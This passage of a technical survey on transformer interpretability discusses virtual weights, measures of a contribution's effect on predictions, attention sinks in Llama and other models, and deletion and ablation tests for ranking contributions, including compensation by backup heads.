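Their one-layer transformer has four attention heads, hidden states with 256 entries and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization, so contributions to the logits are not divided by a number that changes with the input. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. For example, the virtual weight from one token to the logit of another is the inner product of the first token's embedding with the second token's unembedding direction.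 With 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the model has 21 million direct weights from inputs to logits. Connections to and from the 4,096 features that replace the MLP, and connections through the attention heads, bring the total to 331 million. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, so the virtual weights cannot all vary independently.

A weight's effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions:

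effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)].

Here a lists the amount that the weight adds to each logit, and p lists the model's probabilities. Var_p(a) is the variance of these amounts across the vocabulary, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. E is the average over about 537 million positions in the training text. The result approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in nats, between the model's predictions with and without the weight. A weight that adds the same number to every logit has zero variance and therefore zero effectiveness.

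If a weight affects only one logit, by an amount a, the formula becomes ½ · p(1 − p) · a², where p is that token's probability. Suppose a weight adds 2 to a logit. Its effectiveness is 0.5 nats if the token's probability is 0.5, but only 0.002 nats if the probability is 0.001. The exact divergences are 0.43 and 0.0011 nats, so the approximation is rough for such a large change, but it correctly shows that the same addition to a logit can matter hundreds of times more in one context than in another.

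Helpfulness measures whether a weight makes the predictions better or worse, which effectiveness does not. It is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss at each position is −log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the case with a probability of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 if that token came next and lowers it by 0.57 if another token did.

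If the token is correct half of the time, as the model predicts, these two numbers average to 0.43, which is the exact divergence. For any weight, helpfulness equals the divergence wherever the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so it cannot be negative there. A weight can therefore be harmful only if the model's probabilities are wrong in some of the contexts where the weight acts.

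### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

Turner and colleagues give the example of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", even though no single path gives "E" its highest score. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

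The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. But its effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions keep "utions" unlikely. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second. Turner and colleagues call weights like the one to "utions" interference, a side effect of passing so many connections through only 256 dimensions.

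Large weights can be helpful or misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to parts of Chinese characters and were very helpful. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights led to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script weights down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

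A sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model showed a similar pattern. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others were harmful, but the most effective were all helpful. One would expect this if the model's probabilities are mostly accurate where its strongest connections act.

The researchers also removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent of them raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level. Ranking by effectiveness worked better than ranking by size for every kind of connection except negative weights from features to logits.

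This is good evidence that effect on the predictions is a better guide than size, at least in this model. The model is still not simple, since the 15 percent of weights that remain number about 50 million, 17 times the model's original parameter count. Keeping only 1 percent damaged the predictions severely. Helpfulness is more concentrated, with 2.4 percent of a random sample of 7,765 weights accounting for 90 percent of the total benefit. The total benefit was about 13 times the total harm.

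Both measures score one weight at a time, so they share a weakness with the norm. If one weight adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, each can get a high score even though removing both would leave the logit unchanged.

Computation is a further obstacle, and the researchers say that neither measure scales well to the largest models. Effectiveness takes relatively little compute for weights that lead directly to a logit, but the number of weights grows with the square of the vocabulary. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 2.5 billion weights from tokens to logits alone, about 20 times the number of parameters in its smallest version. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for connections inside the network, even in the one-layer model, so the researchers estimated it from samples.

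### Choosing an inner product

One can also apply effectiveness to a contribution c_i, by letting a_i be the amounts that c_i adds to all the logits. This amounts to replacing the Euclidean inner product of two contributions with the covariance of their logit effects, with each token weighted by its probability. The projection share then becomes

share of c_i = Cov_p(a_i, a) / Var_p(a),

where a is the sum of all the a_i. This is the variance share, with the words of the vocabulary in place of the observations. With only two words, it reduces to each contribution's part of the difference between their logits:

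| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection share, Euclidean | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Projection share, by effect on X and Y | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The new shares still add to one and, like other variance shares, are Shapley values. But the link to the Kullback-Leibler divergence holds only for small changes, so it does not cover removing a large contribution.

The Euclidean inner product is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If we multiply the second entry of every final hidden state by 10, after the normalization, and divide the second entry of every unembedding direction by 10, all the logits stay the same, but the norm of B rises from 3.16 to 30. More generally, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can apply any invertible matrix to the hidden states, with a compensating change to the unembedding directions, and add a constant vector to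 all of those directions, without changing any probability. The model's predictions therefore don't determine lengths and angles in this space. To address this problem, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product", in which the directions of concepts that can vary separately are orthogonal.

This argument applies only after the final normalization. Before that step, multiplying one entry by 10 would also change the divisor, and therefore the predictions. The confidence neurons show that the Euclidean norm of the complete hidden state has a function in the network, even if the norms of its parts are of little use for determining which word the model will predict.

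For a hidden state in the middle of the network, a suitable inner product has to take the remaining layers into account. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, do this with the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how each entry of the final hidden state responds to a small change in each entry of the earlier one. If H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding directions under the model's probabilities, then adding a small vector v to the earlier hidden state changes the predictions by approximately

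½ · vᵀ G v, where G = Jᵀ H J.

Other papers use related constructions. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) starts from the same divergence to describe the space of final hidden states. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) carries H back to the input embeddings to score the tokens of a prompt. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) calls the method standard.

Unlike direct logit attribution, G includes indirect effects, because the Jacobian covers every path through the later layers, including changes in attention. It also shows how unequally the directions affect the logits. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions was typically between 2 and 17 percent of the 768, depending on the layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was below 0.2 percent of 4,096, or about eight directions. The second result is less certain, because their approximation for large models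 kept only 50 directions. Both results describe one context at a time, so a direction that has no effect in one sentence may matter in another.

The experiment used G to change the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Replacing G with the Euclidean inner product typically made the disturbance 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large in the early and middle layers of the two larger models. In the deepest layers tested in those models, the difference was not significant. These results support G as a measure of small changes, which is what steering a model in many small steps requires. The experiment did not test whether G also predicts the effect of deleting a whole contribution.

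G also takes far more computation than direct logit attribution, which needs one inner product for each contribution and word. Computing the full matrix is not feasible for a model with 8 billion parameters. Even the approximation takes a few hundred partial runs of the model for each case.

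## The attention sink, where the measures disagree

In most language models, many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever the text is about. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that in a typical prompt, almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. A token that receives this much attention but carries little content is called an attention sink.

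Xiao and colleagues introduced the name "attention sink" in 2023, when they ran models on long texts with a cache that held only the most recent tokens. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) rose enormously once the first tokens left the cache. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites their figures for Llama-2-13B, whose perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens kept and 5,158 without them. Replacing those four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needs some tokens at the start, but it matters little which ones.

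The usual explanation for the sink is that attention weights must add to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to put its attention somewhere, as with the separators in BERT. The first token is available for this because every later token can attend to it.

### Three measures of the first token

Cunningham and Cirone measured the first token's average attention weight, its norm-weighted attention (weight times vector length) and its projection share of the attention layer's output. These are their results on web text:

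| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Projection share | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention but supplies only 14 percent of the output.

The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical, probably because of a copying error, since the paper's entropy figures for the two models differ in five of six cases. The 3B figures are more likely to be wrong, because Cunningham and Cirone repeat the 8B figures in their discussion. They also write that the projection share is lower than the norm-weighted value in all models, but it is higher in the 1B model (0.243 against 0.147).

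The comparison between these two measures is doubtful. Attention weights and projection shares each sum to one, but the formula for the norm-weighted average doesn't include rescaling to a fixed total, so 0.147 and 0.159 may be lengths in the model's own units. If so, the difference between 0.159 and 0.142 doesn't show how much direction matters.

The result also depends on using the output of the whole layer. A head that gives all its attention to the first token outputs only that token's vector, so the token's share within the head is 100 percent. Its share of the layer's output can be small because other heads add much longer vectors.

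### Short vectors that point the other way

The sink's value vector is short even though its hidden state is very long. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in Llama-2-7B. A few entries of a sink token's hidden state are extremely large, and normalization turns it into nearly the same vector in every text. The value matrix hardly amplifies the direction of this vector, so the value vector is close to zero. The query and key matrices, however, give the sink a high attention score. The cosine between ordinary tokens' queries and the sink's key is about 0.5, compared with about −0.2 for ordinary keys.

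A vector's contribution depends on its direction as well as its length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with those of the other tokens, so the sink tends to cancel part of what they add.

Cunningham and Cirone's regressions, which predict the projection share from some of its factors, give very different results for the first token than for the rest:

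| Factors multiplied together | First token | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, norm and cosine together explain 72.5 percent of the variance in the share, and attention explains only 7.9 percent. Differences in attention are a poor guide to differences in the share because the other factors vary too. With those factors fixed, doubling the attention weight still doubles the share, so Cunningham and Cirone go too far in describing the first token's contribution as independent of its attention score.

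### Why the output is shortest before the sink takes all attention

If the sink's vector is short, one might expect a head's output to keep shrinking as the sink takes more attention. Cunningham and Cirone found that it reaches its minimum earlier and then grows again. Let s be the sink's projected value vector and α its attention weight. Let w be the average of the other tokens' vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. The head's output and its squared norm are

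o = α · s + (1 − α) · w,

‖o‖² = α²‖s‖² + 2α(1 − α)⟨s, w⟩ + (1 − α)²‖w‖².

This is exact for any single output. The model assumes that ‖w‖ and ⟨s, w⟩ are roughly the same for every destination token in a head, so that the output's length depends only on α. In most layers, the two straight-line fits supporting this assumption had median R² values above 0.8 and 0.7.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the output moves along a straight line from w to s. It is shortest where this line passes closest to zero:

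α_min = (‖w‖² − ⟨s, w⟩) / ‖s − w‖².

For an example, suppose the ordinary vectors have length 1 and the sink's has length 0.3, about the ratio that Zhang and colleagues found in a masked-text model. Let the cosine be 0.2 between two ordinary vectors and −0.2 between an ordinary vector and the sink's, as in Llama. If the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over very many tokens, ‖w‖² is close to 0.2, the average inner product between two of their vectors, and ⟨s, w⟩ is −0.06. The minimum is then at 0.26 / 0.41, or 63.4 percent attention:

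| Attention to the sink | Length of the output | Sink's share within the head | Length if the sink's vector were zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.34 | −5% | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0% | 0.27 |
| 63.4% | 0.19 | 63% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 103% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0 |

When the sink gets 40 percent of the attention, its share is zero, but the output is only about half as long as it would be if the sink got none. Most of the reduction occurs because the other tokens get less attention, which alone would shorten the output from 0.45 to 0.27. The sink's vector points in the opposite direction and shortens the output further, to 0.24.

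When the sink gets more than 57 percent of the attention, its vector makes the output longer than a zero vector would. In Llama, the sink gets 71 percent on average. If the example is realistic, many heads would have shorter outputs with a zero vector in place of the sink's, so shortening the output can't be the vector's only use.

The early minimum also isn't evidence that the sink's vector opposes w. If the two were at right angles, the output would still be shortest at 69 percent attention, with a length of 0.25. Opposition moves the minimum to 63 percent attention and lowers the length to 0.19. The minimum would be at 100 percent only if the sink's vector were zero or had a cosine of at least 0.67 with w.

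Opposition matters less when the rest of the attention goes to a single token. In that case w has length 1, and the output is shortest when the sink gets 88 percent of the attention. Its length there is 0.27, only slightly below the 0.30 at full attention. This fits Cunningham and Cirone's hypothesis that the sink's opposition cancels some of the "semantic drift", the unwanted contribution that many tiny attention weights can add up to because ordinary value vectors share a direction.

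### Shrinking the sink's vector

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the sink's vector matters by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. They left the attention weights unchanged and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This suggests that the sink is more than a place to put unused attention, since removing its small vector should otherwise have made little difference.

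The experiment shows that the model relies on the sink's vector, but not that it relies on the vector pointing against those of other tokens. The sink's vector is nearly constant, and later layers have adapted to it during training, so removing any constant of similar size might also raise perplexity. A more specific test would replace the vector with one of equal length at right angles to the others.

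Cunningham and Cirone also plotted the head outputs with and without the sink's vector. Short outputs lay outside the cone of directions that contains 90 percent of the ordinary value vectors, but moved inside it when the sink's vector was set to zero. This is expected, because removing the sink's vector leaves a positively weighted average of the ordinary vectors, which will nearly always lie inside their cone. The plot illustrates how the sink changes the sum, but it adds little evidence that this is why the model has a sink.

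### A suppressor or a place to park attention?

Barbero and colleagues give the best-developed version of the passive reading. They examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe had the longest value vector in the head and the marker had the shortest, so the head changes the hidden state substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise. They also changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the opening marker. They conclude that the sink keeps tokens from mixing too much, so it is useful even on the passive reading.

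If the sink switches heads off, removing those heads should have little effect on accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, choosing the heads anew for each input. When they chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could set the outputs of 4.6 percent of heads to zero, on average, and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, within 1 percent of the original. With the best of their other scores for each model, usually the average length of the head's output, they could remove 12.2 percent. Many heads do seem to be inactive, but the length of a head's output identifies them better than its attention to the sink.

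Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found more direct evidence against treating all such heads as inactive. They removed single heads from a model that processes video, audio and text, and tested how often the model reported sights or sounds that weren't there. Two of the heads gave the sink 76 and 78 percent of their attention. Removing one improved the combined result by 1.4 percent, and removing the other worsened it by 3.9 percent. Yoo and colleagues think the sink's value vector works as a bias shared by all tokens. When they rotated the outputs of heads towards it, accuracy on one of the tests rose from 80.1 to 80.8 percent.

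A bias can be active without containing any information about the text. In a model where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the opening marker can attend only to itself, so its value vectors are the same in every text and only the attention weight on them varies. Chen, Lee and colleagues replaced the normalized hidden states of sink tokens with fixed averages, and performance stayed the same. This rules out the sink as a store of information about the text, but it is compatible with the scaling experiment, because the fixed average keeps the vector that Cunningham and Cirone removed. *BOS Summary* (2026) instead lets the opening marker attend to the whole prompt, so that the sink can carry a summary of it.

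*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of sink in image transformers. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting these vectors to zero changed the final hidden states very little. Others had value vectors of normal length, and zeroing them changed the final hidden states considerably. Llama's sink fits neither group neatly, because its value vector is short but removing it still does harm.

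### Small shares and necessary parts

A contribution can be necessary even when its share is small or negative, because the share covers only part of what the token does. Setting the sink's vector to zero removes its contribution but leaves the other attention weights unchanged, and perplexity rises steadily. Dropping the sink from the cache also redistributes the head's attention. If the sink had 70.8 percent, every other weight becomes 3.4 times as large. This kind of removal raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity from 5.40 to 5,158. By taking attention, the sink shrinks the contributions of all the other tokens, but a projection share can't measure this effect because it takes the attention weights as given.

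Even removing the attention itself can be harmless in some models. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) blocked the most-attended token in each head of one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. Over 553 prompts, the score for how well the images matched the text changed by only −0.0005, which was not statistically significant. But blocking these tokens changed the images themselves about six times as much as blocking random tokens did, so the removal is harmless if the image only has to match the text, but not if it has to stay the same.

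Language models can also do without a sink if they have another way to reduce a head's output. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that the sink mainly rescales the other tokens' contributions and adds little itself. They trained models with 2 billion parameters and capped the extreme hidden-state entries that help to produce sinks. Training failed with a cap of 100 or lower. When they added a gate that lets the model scale down attention outputs directly, training succeeded even with a cap of 10. The final loss was then 1.960, compared with 1.964 for the original design without a cap.

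Some recent models instead have a learned sink parameter, which takes up attention without being a token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has such a parameter.

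## Deleting contributions to test a ranking

When two measures rank the same contributions differently, their formulas cannot show which one better reflects what the model uses. Researchers usually test this by deleting some contributions according to each ranking and recording how much the model's predictions change.

### Two deletion tests

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defines two such tests. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer falls after deleting the top-ranked parts, so a good ranking gives a large fall. Sufficiency is how much it falls after deleting all the other parts instead, so a good ranking gives a small fall. Both results depend on how many parts are deleted, so *ERASER* also averages them over several cut-offs.

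Take the three-vector example again, with a model that chooses between the words X and Y from the section on logits. A adds 2 to Y's lead over X, B adds 1 and C adds nothing, which gives Y a probability of 95 percent. These are the falls in that probability, in percentage points:

| Ranking | Order | Top vector deleted | Only top vector kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm | C, B, A | 0 | 45 |
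| Projection share | A, C, B | 22 | 7 |
| General dominance | A, C, B | 22 | 7 |

Projection does better than the norm on both tests. General dominance gives A 61 percent instead of 47, but it gets the same results because the tests use only the order of the scores. The outcome also depends on which two words are compared. If they differed only in the second entry of the hidden state, deleting A would change nothing, while deleting C would move the probabilities from 50–50 to 95–5.

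The two tests can also disagree. Suppose a classifier gives the review "truly great, superb" a 90 percent chance of being positive. Either "great" or "superb" is enough for 80 percent, "truly" adds 10 points when at least one of them is present, and "truly" alone gives 50 percent. Deleting "great" changes nothing, while deleting "truly" lowers the chance by 10 points, so "truly" ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "great" lowers the chance by 10 points, while keeping only "truly" lowers it by 40, so "great" ranks higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between either of them and a third called infidelity. They conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral decision.

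Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It is the average squared error from using the scores to predict how much the output changes under many small or large changes to the input. The main deletion experiments on contributions have not used it, so they give little evidence about whether a share of 0.3, for example, is accurate.

### Four measures in four language models

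Cunningham and Cirone ran both deletion tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared four scores for a source token: its attention weight, the norm of its contribution, that norm divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of its projection share across heads. They averaged each score over the token's own position and all later ones. Then, layer by layer, they set the highest- or lowest-ranked projected value vectors to zero and measured the change in perplexity. The attention weights within a layer stayed the same, but later layers received the altered hidden states.

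On grade-school mathematics problems, projection shares did best on both tests, for every model and every removal rate. Attention weights did worst, and norms were in between. Dividing the norm by the output's length helped slightly, and including the cosine helped most. The results on web text were similar, except that attention weights behaved somewhat differently in DeepSeek-7B when the top-ranked tokens were removed first. Cunningham and Cirone also measured Llama's accuracy on MMLU, BoolQ, Winogrande and Lambada while removing low-ranked tokens. The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates with projection shares than with the other scores.

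They attribute the small gain from dividing by the output's length to differences between heads. This seems wrong, because the divisor is the length of the whole layer's output, which is the same for every head at a given position. Within a layer, the division can change the ranking only by giving more weight to positions where the output is short.

Projection may have done well partly because the test deletes many vectors at once. Suppose each deleted vector has a part of length 0.1 along the output and a part of length 1 at right angles to it, in a random direction. For 10,000 vectors, the parts along the output add up to 1,000, but the parts at right angles mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about 100. Each vector's norm depends almost entirely on the part that cancels. Ranking by absolute value reduces projection's advantage somewhat, because the deleted vectors then include both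 positive and negative shares.

Averaging over later positions could hide some important tokens. If the tenth token of a 512-token text has a share of 0.5 at one later position and zero everywhere else, its average is 0.001. It may be essential for predicting one word and still be among the first tokens deleted in the sufficiency test.

The treatment of attention sinks matters more. Cunningham and Cirone never removed sinks, which they defined as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the opening marker. When they dropped this exemption, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. They take this as evidence that attention wrongly ranks sinks as critical. But a ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness when removing its top tokens does more harm, so by that standard attention ranked the sinks correctly. The exemption makes sense if the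 aim is to find tokens with meaningful content, but the result then applies only to those tokens.

Sinks also affected the sufficiency test for Qwen3-8B, which has several. Most measures gave some of them low scores, so the model deteriorated early. In another variation, the researchers used one threshold for the whole network instead of one per layer. The results became more erratic for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and projection's lead shrank, although it still did best in most cases.

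The experiment did not include general dominance, relative weights or ALTI's distance, which Cunningham and Cirone criticize in an appendix. It is good evidence that projection ranks ordinary tokens better than attention weights or norms do, but it does not show whether projection is better than distance.

### Projection against distance, and single knockouts

Chen and colleagues provide an indirect comparison of projection and distance. Their method, UNPACK, divides credit by projection, while Information Flow Routes uses L1 distance. They tested both on 300 sentences in GPT-2 Small by zeroing input embeddings from either end of the ranking, as in the earlier test. The area between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes. It was 0.066 for AttnLRP, which passes credit backward through the network using different rules, and −0.001 for a random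 order.

The difference of 0.001 is too small to favour either method. Like the earlier tests of ALTI, this one compares whole methods, not formulas for a single sum.

Chen and colleagues left out the opening marker because they consider it to have no causal effect, whereas Cunningham and Cirone exempted sinks because removing them did so much damage. Both may be right about their own experiments, since zeroing the marker's input embedding doesn't necessarily stop the first position from acting as a sink, but zeroing its value vectors removes what the sink contributes.

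UNPACK also scores how strongly one component affects another, based on what the receiving component reads. For an MLP, the score is the norm of the contribution after multiplication by the MLP's input matrix. If that matrix kept only the first and third entries of A, B and C, their scores would be 2, 1 and 1.41, so A would rank first even though its norm before multiplication is the smallest. For an attention head, the score is the standard deviation, across source tokens, of the amounts the contribution adds to the head's attention scores. A contribution that adds 5 to every attention score gets zero, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output.

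The researchers tested these scores on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLPs, and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

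These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer to cover the range of scores, and components with very different scores are easier to rank than similar ones. With only five items, a ranking that swaps two neighbours still has a correlation of 0.9. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the scores with ordinary norms, so it is unclear how much the receiving component's matrix improves the prediction.

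A kind of norm predicts the effect of removing one vector well, but projection did better when Cunningham and Cirone removed many vectors together. The two results are compatible because the norm doesn't account for how several deletions add up.

### Components that contribute to every text

On every prompt, UNPACK gave high credit to components in GPT-2 Small's first layer, like the first-layer head in the earlier example of a repeated name. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had used interventions to map the heads that supply the other name. As controls, Chen and colleagues again used matching sentences without a repeated name.

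They counted how often each component appeared among the contributors to these heads. In layers 2 to 6, the components that Wang's team had identified appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the controls, while the strongest other components appeared at most 19 points less often. First-layer components appeared about as often in the controls, and the leading first-layer heads appeared in nearly every case with or without the task.

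Without a control, these components can rank above the relevant ones. In a second task, GPT-2 had to complete a range of years with a later year, and Chen and colleagues had no matching sentences without the task to use as a control. For three of the four groups of connections that earlier researchers had found, the highest-ranked connection came ninth or tenth. Leaving out the first layer moved it to between second and fourth.

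A deletion test has the same problem, because removing something the network uses for every text will also harm the task of interest. Controls help, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows. Huang deleted each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads in turn and picked the five whose deletion most reduced the log-probability of the right answer on a word-copying task. On new examples, deleting one of these five reduced that log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

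These heads clearly matter for copying, but Huang could not show that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and deleting them also hurt arithmetic. It hurt copying more, by 0.139 nats, but deleting random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time in a larger run.

Huang also warns against measuring accuracy alone. GPT-2 Small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so deletion could not lower its accuracy, even though the log-probabilities changed. On the copying task it was right 99.5 percent of the time, and a deletion could greatly reduce its confidence without changing its answers. The same caution applies to Cunningham and Cirone's downstream tests, where predictions could change even if accuracy did not.

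### What replaces a deleted contribution

Deleting a contribution means giving it some other value, and the choice affects the result. Common choices are:

- **Zero ablation** sets the contribution to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value on another, randomly chosen input.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names.
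- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that damages the model's predictions least.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both the average of a head's output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a contribution is always (5, 0), zero ablation moves the output by 5 and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Projection shares also include the average, while variance shares don't, so zero ablation is the fairer test of projection shares and mean ablation is the fairer test of variance shares. Shrinking the attention sink's value vector towards zero likewise did harm, while replacing its state with a fixed average did not.

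*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It removes information about the input (deletion), and it may also add misleading information (spoofing). For example, a replacement taken from another sentence may cause later layers to act as if they were processing that sentence.

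Optimal ablation replaces a contribution with the constant that gives the lowest loss. It reduces spoofing at least as much as any other replacement that carries no information about the input. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to the average of the losses for the values it may take, and this average cannot be lower than the loss for the best constant.

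Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small's heads and MLPs, using the task with two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zero, not the missing information. The methods also ranked components differently, with a rank correlation with counterfactual ablation of 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

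Like mean ablation, optimal ablation assigns no importance to a constant contribution, even if the model would fail without it. It also requires a separate optimization for each component and task, which would be impractical for the thousands of token contributions in an attention layer.

A simpler error is to zero a block of entries in the attention output as if it were one head's contribution. The output matrix mixes the heads' results, so a head's contribution does not occupy its own block. Huang found code that made this error. Its results had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of correct deletion, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

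### Redundant contributions

If two heads supply the same information and later layers need only one of them, deleting either head alone doesn't change the prediction, but deleting both ruins it. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both look unimportant. Cunningham and Cirone's experiment partly avoids this problem by deleting contributions in bulk, because similar contributions tend to get similar scores and so are deleted together.

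One could also average the effect of each deletion over all subsets of the other contributions, as general dominance does with gains in R². Each of the two heads would then get half the credit. But every subset would require a new run of the network, so this is feasible only with a few contributions or a sample of subsets.

Activation patching can suggest that a component matters when deletion suggests it doesn't. Suppose two components each add 2 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 4, and each would add −3 on a contrasting input. Deleting one component leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same, but patching in its value from the contrasting input changes the lead to −1 and reverses the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases where patching any one component reverses the decision but deleting any one does not.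 Nothing in these cases adapts to the deletion, although the results can look like the network repairing itself.

### Compensation by later layers

In real models, later components do respond to deletions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Three heads copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowers that name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

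Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-deletion effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. This result applies to the norm, and also to the projection share when both components add to the same sum, because identical vectors then have identical shares.

To solve this, Gong and colleagues deleted each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked candidates by how much their effect grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, as a control, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the method requires knowing which heads to remove.

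Components that seem to switch on after a deletion may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied one or two neurons in each of four models that carry much of the information about whether a statement is true. Let λ be 1 when this signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

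contribution = own + γ · λ.

Here, own is what the component contributes when the signal is absent. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition. For example, with own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 once the signal is removed. It looks like a dormant backup that has switched on, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

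Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. This is evidence that the components respond gradually rather than switch suddenly, at least for true-or-false judgments at a single answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also found that zero, mean and resample ablation correspond to different values of λ from one prompt to the next, so studies that use them may measure different amounts of compensation.

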